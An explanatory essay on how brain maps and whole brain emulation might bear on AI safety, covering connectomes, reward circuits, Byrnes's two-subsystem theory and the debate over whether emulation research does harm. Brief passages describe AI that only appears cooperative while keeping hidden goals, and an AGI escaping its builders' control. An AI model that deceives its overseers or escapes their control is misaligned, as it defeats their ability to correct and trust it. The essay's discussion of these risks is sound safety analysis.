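# Connectomics, whole brain emulation and the brain's reward system: what brain maps could contribute to AI safety

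## What a connectome is and why AI safety researchers care about it

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Connectomics is the set of techniques for making and analysing these maps. Most people in the field want to understand how brains work and what goes wrong in brain disease. A smaller group came to it because they were concerned about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about whether faster progress in connectomics would make advanced AI safer or only bring it sooner, and some doubt it would matter much either way.

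### What the map records and what it leaves out

A neuron is a cell that sends signals to other cells. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down its axon, a fibre that can branch to reach thousands of other cells. The axon meets another neuron at a synapse, where the spike usually triggers the release of a neurotransmitter. This chemical crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the chemical and the receptors it binds to. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and the neuropeptides, are chemical signals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs, and they often act well beyond the synapse. Synapses also change with use. A plasticity rule describes how activity strengthens, weakens, creates or removes them, and neuroscientists think these changes store much of what an animal learns.

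Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map shows each neuron's shape and which other neurons it connects to.

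A connectome shows much less of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopy reveals little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the receiving neuron, or which ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current) are in the membrane. These help set how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Hormones and loose neuropeptides are mostly missing too, and no activity is recorded because the tissue is dead. In Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*, the neurotechnologist Patrick Mineault cautions that the static shape of a synapse does not always reveal its strength. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, keeps some of the molecules in place for labelling and could provide some of the missing chemical information.

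The word "connectome" is also used more loosely, which causes confusion. The Human Connectome Project, which began with grants from the US National Institutes of Health in 2010, scanned people with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). As Balwit points out, it mapped connections between brain regions rather than between individual neurons. MRI cannot resolve neurons or synapses. The arguments about AI safety concern maps that resolve single synapses, and no such map of the human brain exists.

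By September 2025, researchers had complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but for mice and humans they had mapped only blocks of brain of about a cubic millimetre, mostly because those brains are so much larger. The worm, whose wiring a team led by Sydney Brenner published in 1986, has 302 neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts a fruit fly at about 140,000, a mouse at 70 million and a human at 86 billion. The count rises roughly 500-fold from worm to fly and again from fly to mouse, then about 1,200-fold from mouse to human.

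### Simulating a brain and emulating one

Some people hope to use a connectome to run the brain it came from on a computer. The standard vocabulary for this goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the roadmap, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some suitable level of detail.

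They also give a formal version. A system has a state x(t) at time t, a rule f that turns the current state and any input into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into output. A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the system if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also identical to f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have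 done.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that produced it, so even if the model imitates the writer well on subjects the diary covers, there is no reason to trust it on others.

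A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation of any particular person's brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran such a simulation, with 86 billion neurons, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons says they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

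Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation would need. Someone who emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the way it processes them, and can ignore the electronics. For brains, modelling neurons and synapses may be enough, or the model may have to include individual molecules; Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that emulating a brain requires only a database of low-level facts about it and the local rules that determine how it changes from one moment to the next. A team could then emulate a brain without understanding why the cortex is organised as it is or how the parts produce intelligence. This hypothesis matters for safety because, if it is wrong, a project to emulate a human would have to work out much of how human intelligence operates along the way, and AI developers could use that knowledge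 before the emulation was ready.

### Reward, and where it comes from

The other hope for connectomes concerns motivation, and its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score, called reward, that measures how well it is doing. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses the chess program AlphaZero to illustrate this. AlphaZero's reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the program develops all of its strategy from that one rule.

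How does a score change behaviour? In temporal-difference learning, a widely used method, the program keeps a running estimate V of how much reward each situation will lead to. After every step it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimate for the situation before the step, and V(s′) is the estimate for the situation after it. The factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected. The program then raises its estimate and can favour the action that led there. Some dopamine neurons in animals fire in a pattern that closely parallels this error. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* counts this finding among the successes of the exchange between brain science and AI.

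The equation takes r as given. That is fine for chess, because a programmer can write the rule for r in a few lines. In an animal's brain, r has to reflect hunger, pain, loneliness and embarrassment, each in the right circumstances, and no programmer is there to write the rule. How the brain computes reward is therefore a separate question from how reward changes behaviour. The rule the brain uses to compute reward is its reward function.

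Songbirds show that this computation can be elaborate. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk describes how dopamine neurons in the bird's brain respond to whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal, and the performance stays as it is. The bird's brain has to store a song, compare each note with it and switch the comparison off when the audience changes, and the equation includes none of these steps.

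### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a theory of where the two jobs take place. It is his synthesis of the neuroscience literature and not a settled result.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, the striatum lies deep beneath it, and the cerebellum sits under it at the back of the head. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that these regions, together with the hippocampus and some smaller structures, start out producing signals no more helpful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only by learning. He calls them the learning subsystem, and they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The rest is the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. In this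 theory, the genome specifies the steering circuits closely, and they work from birth. They run reflexes, supply innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company, and send the learning subsystem its reward signals.

The genome still shapes a cortex that learns "from scratch", by setting its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast its different parts learn. On this view, though, the genome cannot supply the content. It could not specify which cortical neurons will one day represent "a scientist whose work I admire", and yet a blunder in front of such a person brings on shame. Byrnes's solution, as Asterisk explains it, is a set of circuits in the learning subsystem that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, which is how an old reflex comes to respond to ideas that did not exist when it evolved.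 A Thought Assessor that predicts laughter might begin with tickling and peekaboo, where a baby meets a hint of danger in a safe setting, and extend over the years to jokes and awkward silences.

The most striking evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain, published in 2023, that sort neurons by the genes they express. Chen and Macosko observe that the greatest variety of cell types is in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep structures, even though other regions have more neurons. In the learning subsystem, larger regions contain many more neurons but few new types, whereas in the steering regions the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons. Their explanation is that a general learning machine grows by adding copies of the same parts, while every separate drive or reflex needs its own circuit.

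That fits Byrnes's picture well, though the support is less independent of him than it looks. He had no influence on the atlases, but Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing. The counts are also much better evidence for one half of his theory than for the other. They suggest that the hypothalamus holds a great many specialised circuits, but they do not show that the cortex starts out useless. The thalamus, a deep structure that exchanges signals with the cortex, is also rich in cell types, although Byrnes treats much of its work as part of the cortex's learning.

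Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. People whose doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus have reported sudden despair and shame. These results show that the cells can trigger a drive, but not that they compute when the drive is needed.

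Byrnes bases his claim that the cortex learns from scratch partly on its uniformity. Patches of cortex that handle vision, language and planning look much alike, which makes sense if one learning procedure runs everywhere on different inputs. He also cites research on newborns, including a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that cortical control of movement is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. He acknowledges that this kind of evidence can easily mislead. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Abilities seen in a three-month-old may have been learned, since the infant has already been awake for about four million seconds.

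Some evidence counts against the theory. If experimenters suture an animal's eyelids shut before it has seen anything, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to edges at particular angles. A defender of the theory can answer that the cortex learns from waves of spontaneous activity that sweep the retina before the eyes open. Blocking these waves does disrupt the visual cortex badly. But the more learning the theory places before birth, the harder it is to say what observation would count against it.

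The steering regions also change with experience. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it repeatedly wins fights, and one in rats increases the appetite for salt after repeated deprivation. In the brainstem, the superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight and sound aligned, and can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes replies that such circuits adjust a handful of settings, perhaps only one, while a learning algorithm may adjust millions. He accepts that there is no sharp line between the two in principle, but finds the division fairly clean in practice.

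There is good evidence for the first half of the theory, that many basic drives depend on specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second half, that everything useful in the cortex comes from learning, is a bolder claim, and Byrnes himself is unsure how far it is from mainstream opinion. Asterisk, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The safety case for connectomes depends mainly on the first half, since the aim is to find the circuits that compute social drives. The worry that brain maps could reveal how human intelligence works depends more on how the cortex learns.

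### Two uses and a quarrel

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people intend, rather than something else its training happened to favour. A misaligned system could do more harm the more capable it is, so the problem matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

AI safety researchers see two uses for connectomes. Byrnes expects AGI to eventually use the same learning principles as the human brain, and calls this brain-like AGI. Its builders would have to give it a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that reliably produces concern for other people. Human brains contain one that often does, so he wants maps that would help researchers work out how it operates. The second use is whole brain emulation. The argument is that if AI has to become powerful, it might be better to start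 from a copy of a decent human being than from a system with unfamiliar motives. Schons took up brain emulation largely in the hope that it would reduce the risks from advanced AI, but has become less certain that it will because AI is developing so quickly.

Critics and defenders of brain research agree on some points. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) grants that a complete solution to emulation would be a great thing. It objects to partial success, which it considers far more likely and which could give AI developers some of the brain's abilities without the rest of the person. In the discussion below that essay, a defender of connectomics, evidently Byrnes, mostly agrees about emulation projects in general but disagrees about brain maps, which he thinks would teach much more about drives than about intelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the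 AI transition* (2026) is sceptical for different reasons, arguing that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work and would not obviously be more trustworthy. Byrnes's own programme also depends on his forecast that large language models will not scale to general intelligence. Asterisk concedes that if they do, his model of the brain offers little insight into AI safety.

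## The case for advancing connectomics

Byrnes has made the fullest argument that brain maps would make AI safer. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he asks whether faster progress in connectomics would make the arrival of AGI go better or worse, or make no difference. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster.) He wrote for people who can direct money or their own careers towards one technology rather than another. Doing this to advance protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technology development. Byrnes considers forecasts of how a technology will affect the arrival of AGI so uncertain that the most anyone can hope for is to beat chance.

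He relies heavily on wiring data but does not produce it. By 2023 he had read probably hundreds of papers based on neural tracers, substances that researchers inject into a small patch of brain to see where its fibres lead. He would happily have traded twenty brain-scanning papers for one tracer paper. A connectome would give the same kind of information about every neuron at once.

His case comes down to seven premises, though he does not number them himself:

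1. AGI will probably learn in roughly the way the human brain does, so its builders will have to choose its innate drives.
2. AGI is more likely to go well if researchers understand human social drives before they understand how the cortex learns.
3. Connectomes would help greatly in explaining those drives.
4. Connectomes would help only slightly in explaining how the cortex learns.
5. An emulation of a decent person would be safer than an AGI trained from nothing.
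6. If researchers already have a human connectome, emulation could arrive at about the same time as brain-like AGI, or slightly earlier.
7. The maps can arrive soon enough to matter.

Premises 1 to 4 form an argument about motives, and premises 5 and 6 form one about emulation. Both depend on premise 7, but the argument about motives could succeed even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

### Why the order of discovery matters

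Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social drives before they work out how the cortex learns, ideally a very long time before. If they understood the cortex first, engineers could build a machine that learns as well as a person does, and they would have to give it a reward function. Some might sincerely want to make it compassionate but not know how, and others would be in a hurry and put in something crude. Knowing how to build a social drive is fairly harmless without a powerful learner to put it in, so that knowledge can wait until someone needs it.

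Byrnes thinks neuroscience has its priorities backwards. He estimates that almost all the best researchers with a gift for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study the hypothalamus and brainstem only at the few places that connect directly to the learning machinery, such as the dopamine cells of the midbrain. In the temporal-difference equation, they study how the brain uses the reward r, while Byrnes wants to know how it calculates r. His estimate is one well-read person's impression, and he gives no count of researchers or papers.

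The cortex is also easier to understand, in his view, because it is so uniform that understanding one patch helps a great deal with the rest. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Chen and Macosko locate the greatest variety of cell types, researchers have to work out hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits one by one. They mostly study these circuits when they are relevant to a disease. They know a lot about hunger, for example, because of obesity. Drives that aren't linked to a well-funded area of disease research get much less attention.

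A whole-brain connectome would include neglected circuits as well as popular ones, without anyone having to justify a grant for each. Byrnes expects this to be extremely helpful, though people would still have to interpret the wiring and test their interpretations by experiment. Ideally, the maps would also show which neurons make neuropeptides and which have receptors for them. He most wants human maps, because he seriously worries that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He expects much less from maps of the cortex, which would mainly record what one individual has learned and reveal the learning rule only indirectly. He guesses that neuroscientists already have hundreds of thousands of papers on how the cortex is structured.

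Byrnes cares about the date as well as the order. If researchers take longer to understand the cortex, brain-like AGI comes later and alignment researchers have more time. A delay could let another kind of AI reach AGI first, but this does not sway him much because he expected language models to plateau and, in any case, could not tell which kind of AGI would be better. He looked at other things that will change with time, including computer security, the price of chips and relations between countries, and found none that mattered as much as time for alignment research.

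This makes Byrnes's argument depend heavily on premise 4. If the drives were going to be discovered first anyway, a mapping technology that brought both discoveries forward by five years would preserve that order, but alignment researchers would lose five years. For the argument to work, connectomes must help with drives much more than with learning, and their help with learning must also be small in absolute terms.

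### What a copied person would offer

People concerned about AI risk had traditionally regarded emulation before AGI as desirable but unrealistic, and Byrnes shared that view. Emulation appeals to them because they would know roughly what to expect. A kind and reasonably clever person should become a kind and reasonably clever emulation, whereas an AGI trained from scratch might have alien motives, and nobody could be sure in advance how capable it would be.

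Byrnes lists three things people might do with emulations. They could make many copies, speed them up and let them spend what would feel like centuries in comfortable virtual surroundings, thinking about how to align and deploy AI. Governments could legalise emulations and permanently ban all other AGI, so that emulations do the work other AGI would have done. Or engineers could start from an emulation and build a stronger mind, for instance by keeping its innate drives and greatly enlarging its cortex. He does not know whether enlarging the cortex this way would be possible, wise or safe. A reviewer of his essay suggested that an AI could also study an emulation to infer human values, which might work even if the emulation ran too slowly to do anything useful itself.

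Byrnes himself had raised a problem with the plan for fast copies in an earlier post. Faithful copies of people should be as likely as the originals to accidentally build an AGI that escapes their control. He left the question open, saying only that it might be more complicated. The best answer is probably that the copies would have far longer to think before anyone had to act. But the extra time helps only if neither the copies nor anyone outside the project builds anything dangerous in the meantime.

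### Koene's objection

In an interview for the podcast *Brain Inspired*, Randal Koene, the neuroengineer who coined the term "whole brain emulation", gave a reason to doubt that emulation could come first. He might once have sided with Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that a team can copy a brain without understanding all of it, but he now calls that "a bit naïve". The team has to collect the right data, convert it into the right parameters, put them into the right model, and test each step. Before it can check whether a model matches a particular person's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, it needs a fairly good understanding of what human hippocampi do. Koene still thinks the personal details can come from the scan, without anyone understanding them.

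Writing about AI safety, Byrnes concludes that by the time researchers know enough about brains to emulate one, they will already know enough to build brain-like AGI, and somebody will presumably do so. His reasoning differs from Koene's. He thinks a faithful copy of a brain is much harder to make than an AGI, because an AGI needs only the brain's main algorithms, while the copy also needs a mass of biological detail.

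Anyone can run a program that factorises large numbers without knowing how it works, because engineers understand perfectly how a processor carries out instructions. If researchers understood neurons equally well, they could run a copied brain without knowing how it works. Byrnes argues that they do not and will not, at least from studying neurons alone, because some of the details that matter will be subtle, and researchers will not measure them unless they know enough about the brain's algorithm to look for them.

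The economist Robin Hanson takes the other side. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes his argument at length ("uploading" is another word for emulation). Hanson argues that the brain's function is to process signals and that evolution made it do this robustly, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the rest of its chemistry. Engineers have already relied on such a separation to make artificial ears. Researchers could therefore model how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs, connect the models according to a brain scan, and get a working brain. Hanson may be right that this is eventually possible, but he says only that understanding brain cells that well will take at most a thousand years, so his argument does little to show that emulation could arrive before AGI.

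Some readers of Byrnes's posts proposed a shortcut around both positions, which was to record large amounts of a person's brain activity and behaviour and train a neural network to predict what comes next. Byrnes objects that this would not produce an emulation because, much like the model trained on a diary, the network would lack any memory that never came to mind during recording. It would also miss many of the signals between brain and body, such as pain, hunger and hormone levels, which he thinks matter a great deal for motivation. A good imitation is not enough, since the safety argument relies on the copy having the same motives as the original.

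### A human connectome in advance

Hanson's route would lead to a program that is an enormous list of individual neurons, with the properties and connections of each. Byrnes expects his route to lead to something closer to unusually complicated machine-learning software. People could read its learning algorithms, and only the data loaded into them, which hold one person's memories, beliefs and desires, would be an illegible mass of numbers.

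Byrnes says he would prefer Hanson to be right. If a file perfectly simulated someone clever and kind but was unreadable, random changes would mostly just break it, so it would be useful for little except running that person. Readable code is easier to misuse. Someone could train a new version with ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its normal drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. A secret project with good internal controls might refuse to do this, but Byrnes expects that other people would try it once the method was public.

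Whichever route is right, the first step is to measure a human connectome. Byrnes suspects this is also the slow and expensive step, perhaps requiring giant warehouses full of microscopes. He therefore wants to start now, which he hopes will weaken Koene's objection. If nobody has scanned a human brain by the time researchers understand its algorithms, AGI developers can begin at once while the emulation project waits years for its data. If the connectome has already been measured, both can begin together. Byrnes thinks emulations and other brain-like AGI might then arrive at nearly the same time. With very good secrecy and some luck, emulations might even exist for a year or two before other brain-like AGI does.

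Byrnes also gives reasons why emulation might still take years longer. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may be very different from how neurons run them, in which case engineers would have to translate a person's memories into a different format, possibly with losses. AGI developers can fill gaps in their understanding with components they invent, but that doesn't help someone copying a particular person. The scan may also lack some essential kind of data. Finally, an adult's brain has spent decades learning to control one body in one world, so it may adapt badly to a virtual body and world. Byrnes finds this last problem less worrying, since people adapt to paralysis and the removal of glands.

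Premise 6 is thus the weakest part of his case, and he does not present it as likely. It also fits poorly with the first use he proposes for emulations. To do even two centuries of thinking in two years, the copies would have to run a hundred times faster than living people, starting almost as soon as the first one worked. A shorter period could still be useful, but the experts could work on alignment unhurriedly only if they ran very fast or other AGI were effectively banned.

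### Why the drives still have to come first

Byrnes readily accepts that a connectome is not enough to emulate a brain. Much of the chemistry is missing, and so are glial cells, the brain's other main class of cell besides neurons, and any information stored in the activity of genes. He thinks it is hopeless to measure and simulate everything down to the inside of each cell. Researchers have to separate what is essential from what is incidental, and he does not see how they could do that without understanding what the part in question does. He proposes that they need four ingredients to understand a part of the brain well enough to simulate it:

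- observations that constrain the answer, such as wiring, recordings of activity and the effects of damage;
- ideas about what that part of the brain is designed to do;
- ideas about an algorithm that could plausibly do it;
- enough hours of work to fit all of this together.

Researchers would not learn from a wiring map of a songbird's song circuits, for example, that the young bird is trying to copy a tutor. Once they suspect that, they can ask how the bird might compare each note with its memory, and then look for wiring that could make the comparison. The map would be very useful at that stage, but it supplies only part of the first ingredient. More maps should therefore help most where researchers already have decent ideas but lack observations. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus is such a place. It is less clear whether researchers have enough good ideas about social drives to test with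 the maps.

A further problem would arise if researchers understood the cortex but not the circuits behind human kindness, and tried to emulate someone anyway. The copy might be as intelligent as the original but have the wrong innate drives, and so lack what was supposed to make it safe. Byrnes wonders whether such "weird, mad" emulations might still have some use. Perhaps a team could run one for a minute or so, before it became completely deranged, ask what felt wrong and adjust the drives accordingly. He offers this only as a passing thought.

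So emulation does not avoid the problem of understanding human motives. Premise 5 holds only if researchers first understand the social drives, or at least copy them correctly. If they understand the drives before they understand the cortex, Byrnes thinks the prospects improve for both emulation and brain-like AGI. He would still lean towards emulation, because an emulation starts with what an adult has already learned. A brain-like AGI would have to learn everything from scratch, which he considers a major problem for safety.

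These benefits depend on the maps arriving in time. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that he was "not crazy" to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and whole human ones in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the adult fly brain replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic, and that AGI would arrive by other means well before emulation. Byrnes answered that he had called these dates possible, not likely. He agreed that existing methods would not scale without an extraordinary amount of money, but had more hope for newer ones, particularly those of the non-profit E11 Bio.

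### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, and Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, have used the argument about motives to ask the US Congress to fund a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. It would map the complete brains of five small mammals and publish the results for anyone to use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published the proposal. The initiative would cost $150 million over five years, with $50 million for microscopes, robots and data storage and $100 million for staff, materials and computing. That is in line with their forecast that a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million than the $1 billion once projected.

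| Year | What the initiative would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes, check the tissue preparation and release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Deliver the connectome of a male mouse, annotated with cell types and all major neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and launch an online viewer that any AI laboratory can query |
| 4 | Add three more species and hold a public hackathon where alignment researchers search for steering circuits |
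| 5 | Finish the datasets, open the facility to paying outside users and plan further work with federal agencies |

The second year looks by far the hardest. In about twelve months, the team would have to go from a pilot covering 2 per cent of a mouse brain's roughly 500 cubic millimetres to a finished brain. The schedule also gives no date for the fifth brain, which would be the female mouse's.

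Payne and Marblestone chose the animals for their contrasting social instincts. They start with male and female laboratory mice. The prairie vole contrasts sharply with the mouse because it forms monogamous bonds. The tree shrew is closer to primates and fiercely territorial. The naked mole-rat lives in colonies somewhat like those of ants, and its unusual cooperation might show another way that rewards for helping others can evolve. By comparing the five brains, researchers could see which circuits the species share and which vary with their social lives. They would also be less likely to mistake one animal's peculiarities for a general rule. Payne and Marblestone do not say why they want both sexes of mouse, but males and females differ in how they mate, fight and care for young, so comparing them is also useful for studying drives.

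The plan covers five brains, one of each kind, so if a circuit differs between the vole and the mouse, researchers could not tell from the maps alone whether the species differ or only those two individuals. The animals also differ in many ways besides their social lives. In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. The prairie vole and the meadow vole might suit that comparison better than the vole and the mouse, because they are close relatives but the meadow vole does not usually form lasting pairs.

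Payne and Marblestone propose giving the work to a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with full-time staff that builds one product and then closes. They doubt that companies would pay for a map that everyone can use freely. They argue that university laboratories cannot keep dozens of engineers on a single goal for five years while their researchers pursue tenure and short grants. Both men have a stake in this model. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered it and set up E11 Bio, among other organisations. The new organisation would use the kind of technology E11 Bio is developing.

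Payne and Marblestone take the argument about AI further than Byrnes, who is mainly concerned with a future brain-like AGI. They want to help with the systems that companies are building now, which developers train partly on people's ratings of their answers. They argue that this training shapes a system's outward behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals unchanged, and they compare the result to a sociopath who has learned to appear cooperative. Mammals have several reward signals, which sometimes compete and so help to restrain impulses. A comparative atlas could give AI developers a reference design for something similar.

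*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), to which Payne and Marblestone contributed, presents humans as a model for safe AI in general. People cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely and understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. AI developers might learn from these abilities as well as from human motivation.

Marblestone is more cautious in Asterisk than in the request to Congress. In Asterisk, he warns against overselling brain research as a near-term way to align AI, since even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. He also thinks testing Byrnes's ideas would take mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and probably more than a few years. The request to Congress also has medical aims, including better treatments for autism, schizophrenia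 and depression, and these aims do not depend on any view about AI.

The initiative would test premise 3 more directly than any other option, because it would give researchers the complete reward circuitry of several mammals to try to explain. It would not map a human brain, so it would do little for emulation except improve the technology. It also would not resolve Byrnes's worry about chimpanzees. If human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees, researchers could still learn from a mouse or a vole how a mammal's brain computes a social drive, but they would need human tissue to find out which drives people have.

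## The case that brain emulation research does harm

A team trying to emulate a human brain will have to spend years on simpler models, first of single neurons, then of patches of cortex, then perhaps of whole animal brains. AI developers could use those models even if the team never finishes. For this reason, some people who would welcome a finished emulation think that trying to build one does more harm than good.

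### How the worry developed

Opinion used to be more favourable. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon suggests it might be safer because people already know a lot about human psychology, which would help a project choose whom to copy and design institutions that give the copies good incentives. Many fast copies could also monitor later, less human AI.

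Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit reached a different conclusion. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if AI designed from scratch came first, but their collective best guess was still that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, mainly because doing so would bring superintelligent machines sooner. They also expected brain-inspired AI to arrive before emulation. When a reader of their report questioned this, another replied that some parts of the brain are simpler than others, so researchers will be able to simulate those first. A third thought some kinds of emulation research might still contribute little to brain-inspired AI, which is close to what Byrnes now believes about connectomics.

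In a profile of emulation for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton (2022) also warned that the technology could help people build less safe kinds of AI. But Hilton thought society would get some warning, because researchers would emulate simple animals such as worms before they emulated humans.

### The argument in five steps

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* turns the worry into a general argument, in which the gradual path is the source of the danger. Its author, evidently the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, assumes that superhuman AGI would most likely wipe out humanity. He has high hopes for a true emulation, by which he means a program that behaves as a human would even over long periods. Such a person could make themselves more intelligent and then find some way to stop AGI from killing everyone. He argues as follows:

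1. An emulation has to reproduce many features of the brain, and some are much harder to reproduce than others.
2. Researchers will therefore master some features long before the rest, and will produce partial brain emulations on the way.
3. Some partial emulations will contain part of what makes human brains so capable, which makes them useful to AI developers.
4. Developers will take them.
5. The research therefore does harm unless it succeeds completely, and it is much more likely to get stuck partway.

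The first two steps are the easiest to accept. Electrical signals last milliseconds, while changes in gene activity unfold over hours or days. Some regions are harder to reach than others, and every scanning method gives up something, such as coverage, to gain something else, such as resolution. Advocates of emulation also plan intermediate stages. Schons expects models of fruit flies or fish larvae first, then mice, then humans. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the most promising path begins with a small worm. Nobody has reason to expect a scanner to produce no data for the first 95 per cent of its development and then everything at once, though this is possible in principle.

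The third step rests on the claim that a project can't come far towards emulating a human without making something powerful, because human brains are powerful, and that other people can then use what it has made. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "partial emulation" broadly, to include even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron and the methods and tools for making such models.

He supports the fourth step with the example of AI safety research. In his view, alignment researchers who worked publicly on ideas relevant to AGI helped developers build more capable systems but did not learn how to align them. He expects developers to find uses for parts of the brain just as quickly, and notes that Flourish, a company with $500 million, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

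Whether the fifth step follows depends on the size of the benefit and harm as well as their probabilities. Suppose a project has a probability p of finishing, with benefit B, and a probability q of producing partial results that developers use, with harm H. It does more harm than good if qH is greater than pB. If p were 2 per cent and q were 50 per cent, the benefit would have to be more than 25 times the harm to justify the project. Benson-Tilsen makes a good case that q is much larger than p, but his pessimism about AGI makes B and H harder to compare. If AGI will probably kill everyone anyway, humanity would lose some years by hastening it, along with whatever chance of rescue those years held, while a successful emulation might save everyone.

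He does not extend the argument to all brain research, because he thinks emulation is so difficult that ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. A project that aims at emulation is different because it has to look for whatever emulation still requires.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Nobody expects to measure everything about a human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues suggest inferring some of the missing information. Researchers would measure both the structure and the activity of neurons in small animals, train models to predict one from the other, and apply those models to larger brains.

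Benson-Tilsen objects that filling gaps in an emulation by training undermines the reason for wanting one. People expect a copied person to be safe because the copy works as a human does. Training finds something that does the job, and there are many ways to do it besides the human one. Developers can also measure whether a system is useful much more easily than whether it is humanlike or good. Training a system to imitate people does not solve this, since language models imitate people fairly well without generalising as people do. So filling more gaps by training makes the system more capable but may make it hardly any more human. He imagines a hybrid that matches a person for thirty seconds and then slowly drifts, because its substitute learning algorithms work about as well as those of human neurons but differently. The team would also have shown developers how to combine pieces of brain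 with ordinary machine learning.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, training a model until its outputs match the brain's can give a simulation, but does not ensure that the model follows the same internal rule as the brain. How much this matters depends on what the team trains the model on. In 2024, two groups published models of parts of the fruit fly's brain, with parameters set by training on task performance or overall behaviour. Many mechanisms that no fly has could produce the same results. In 2021, by contrast, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Researchers can also use a rule like that to fill in missing parameters, but they can check it against real cells.

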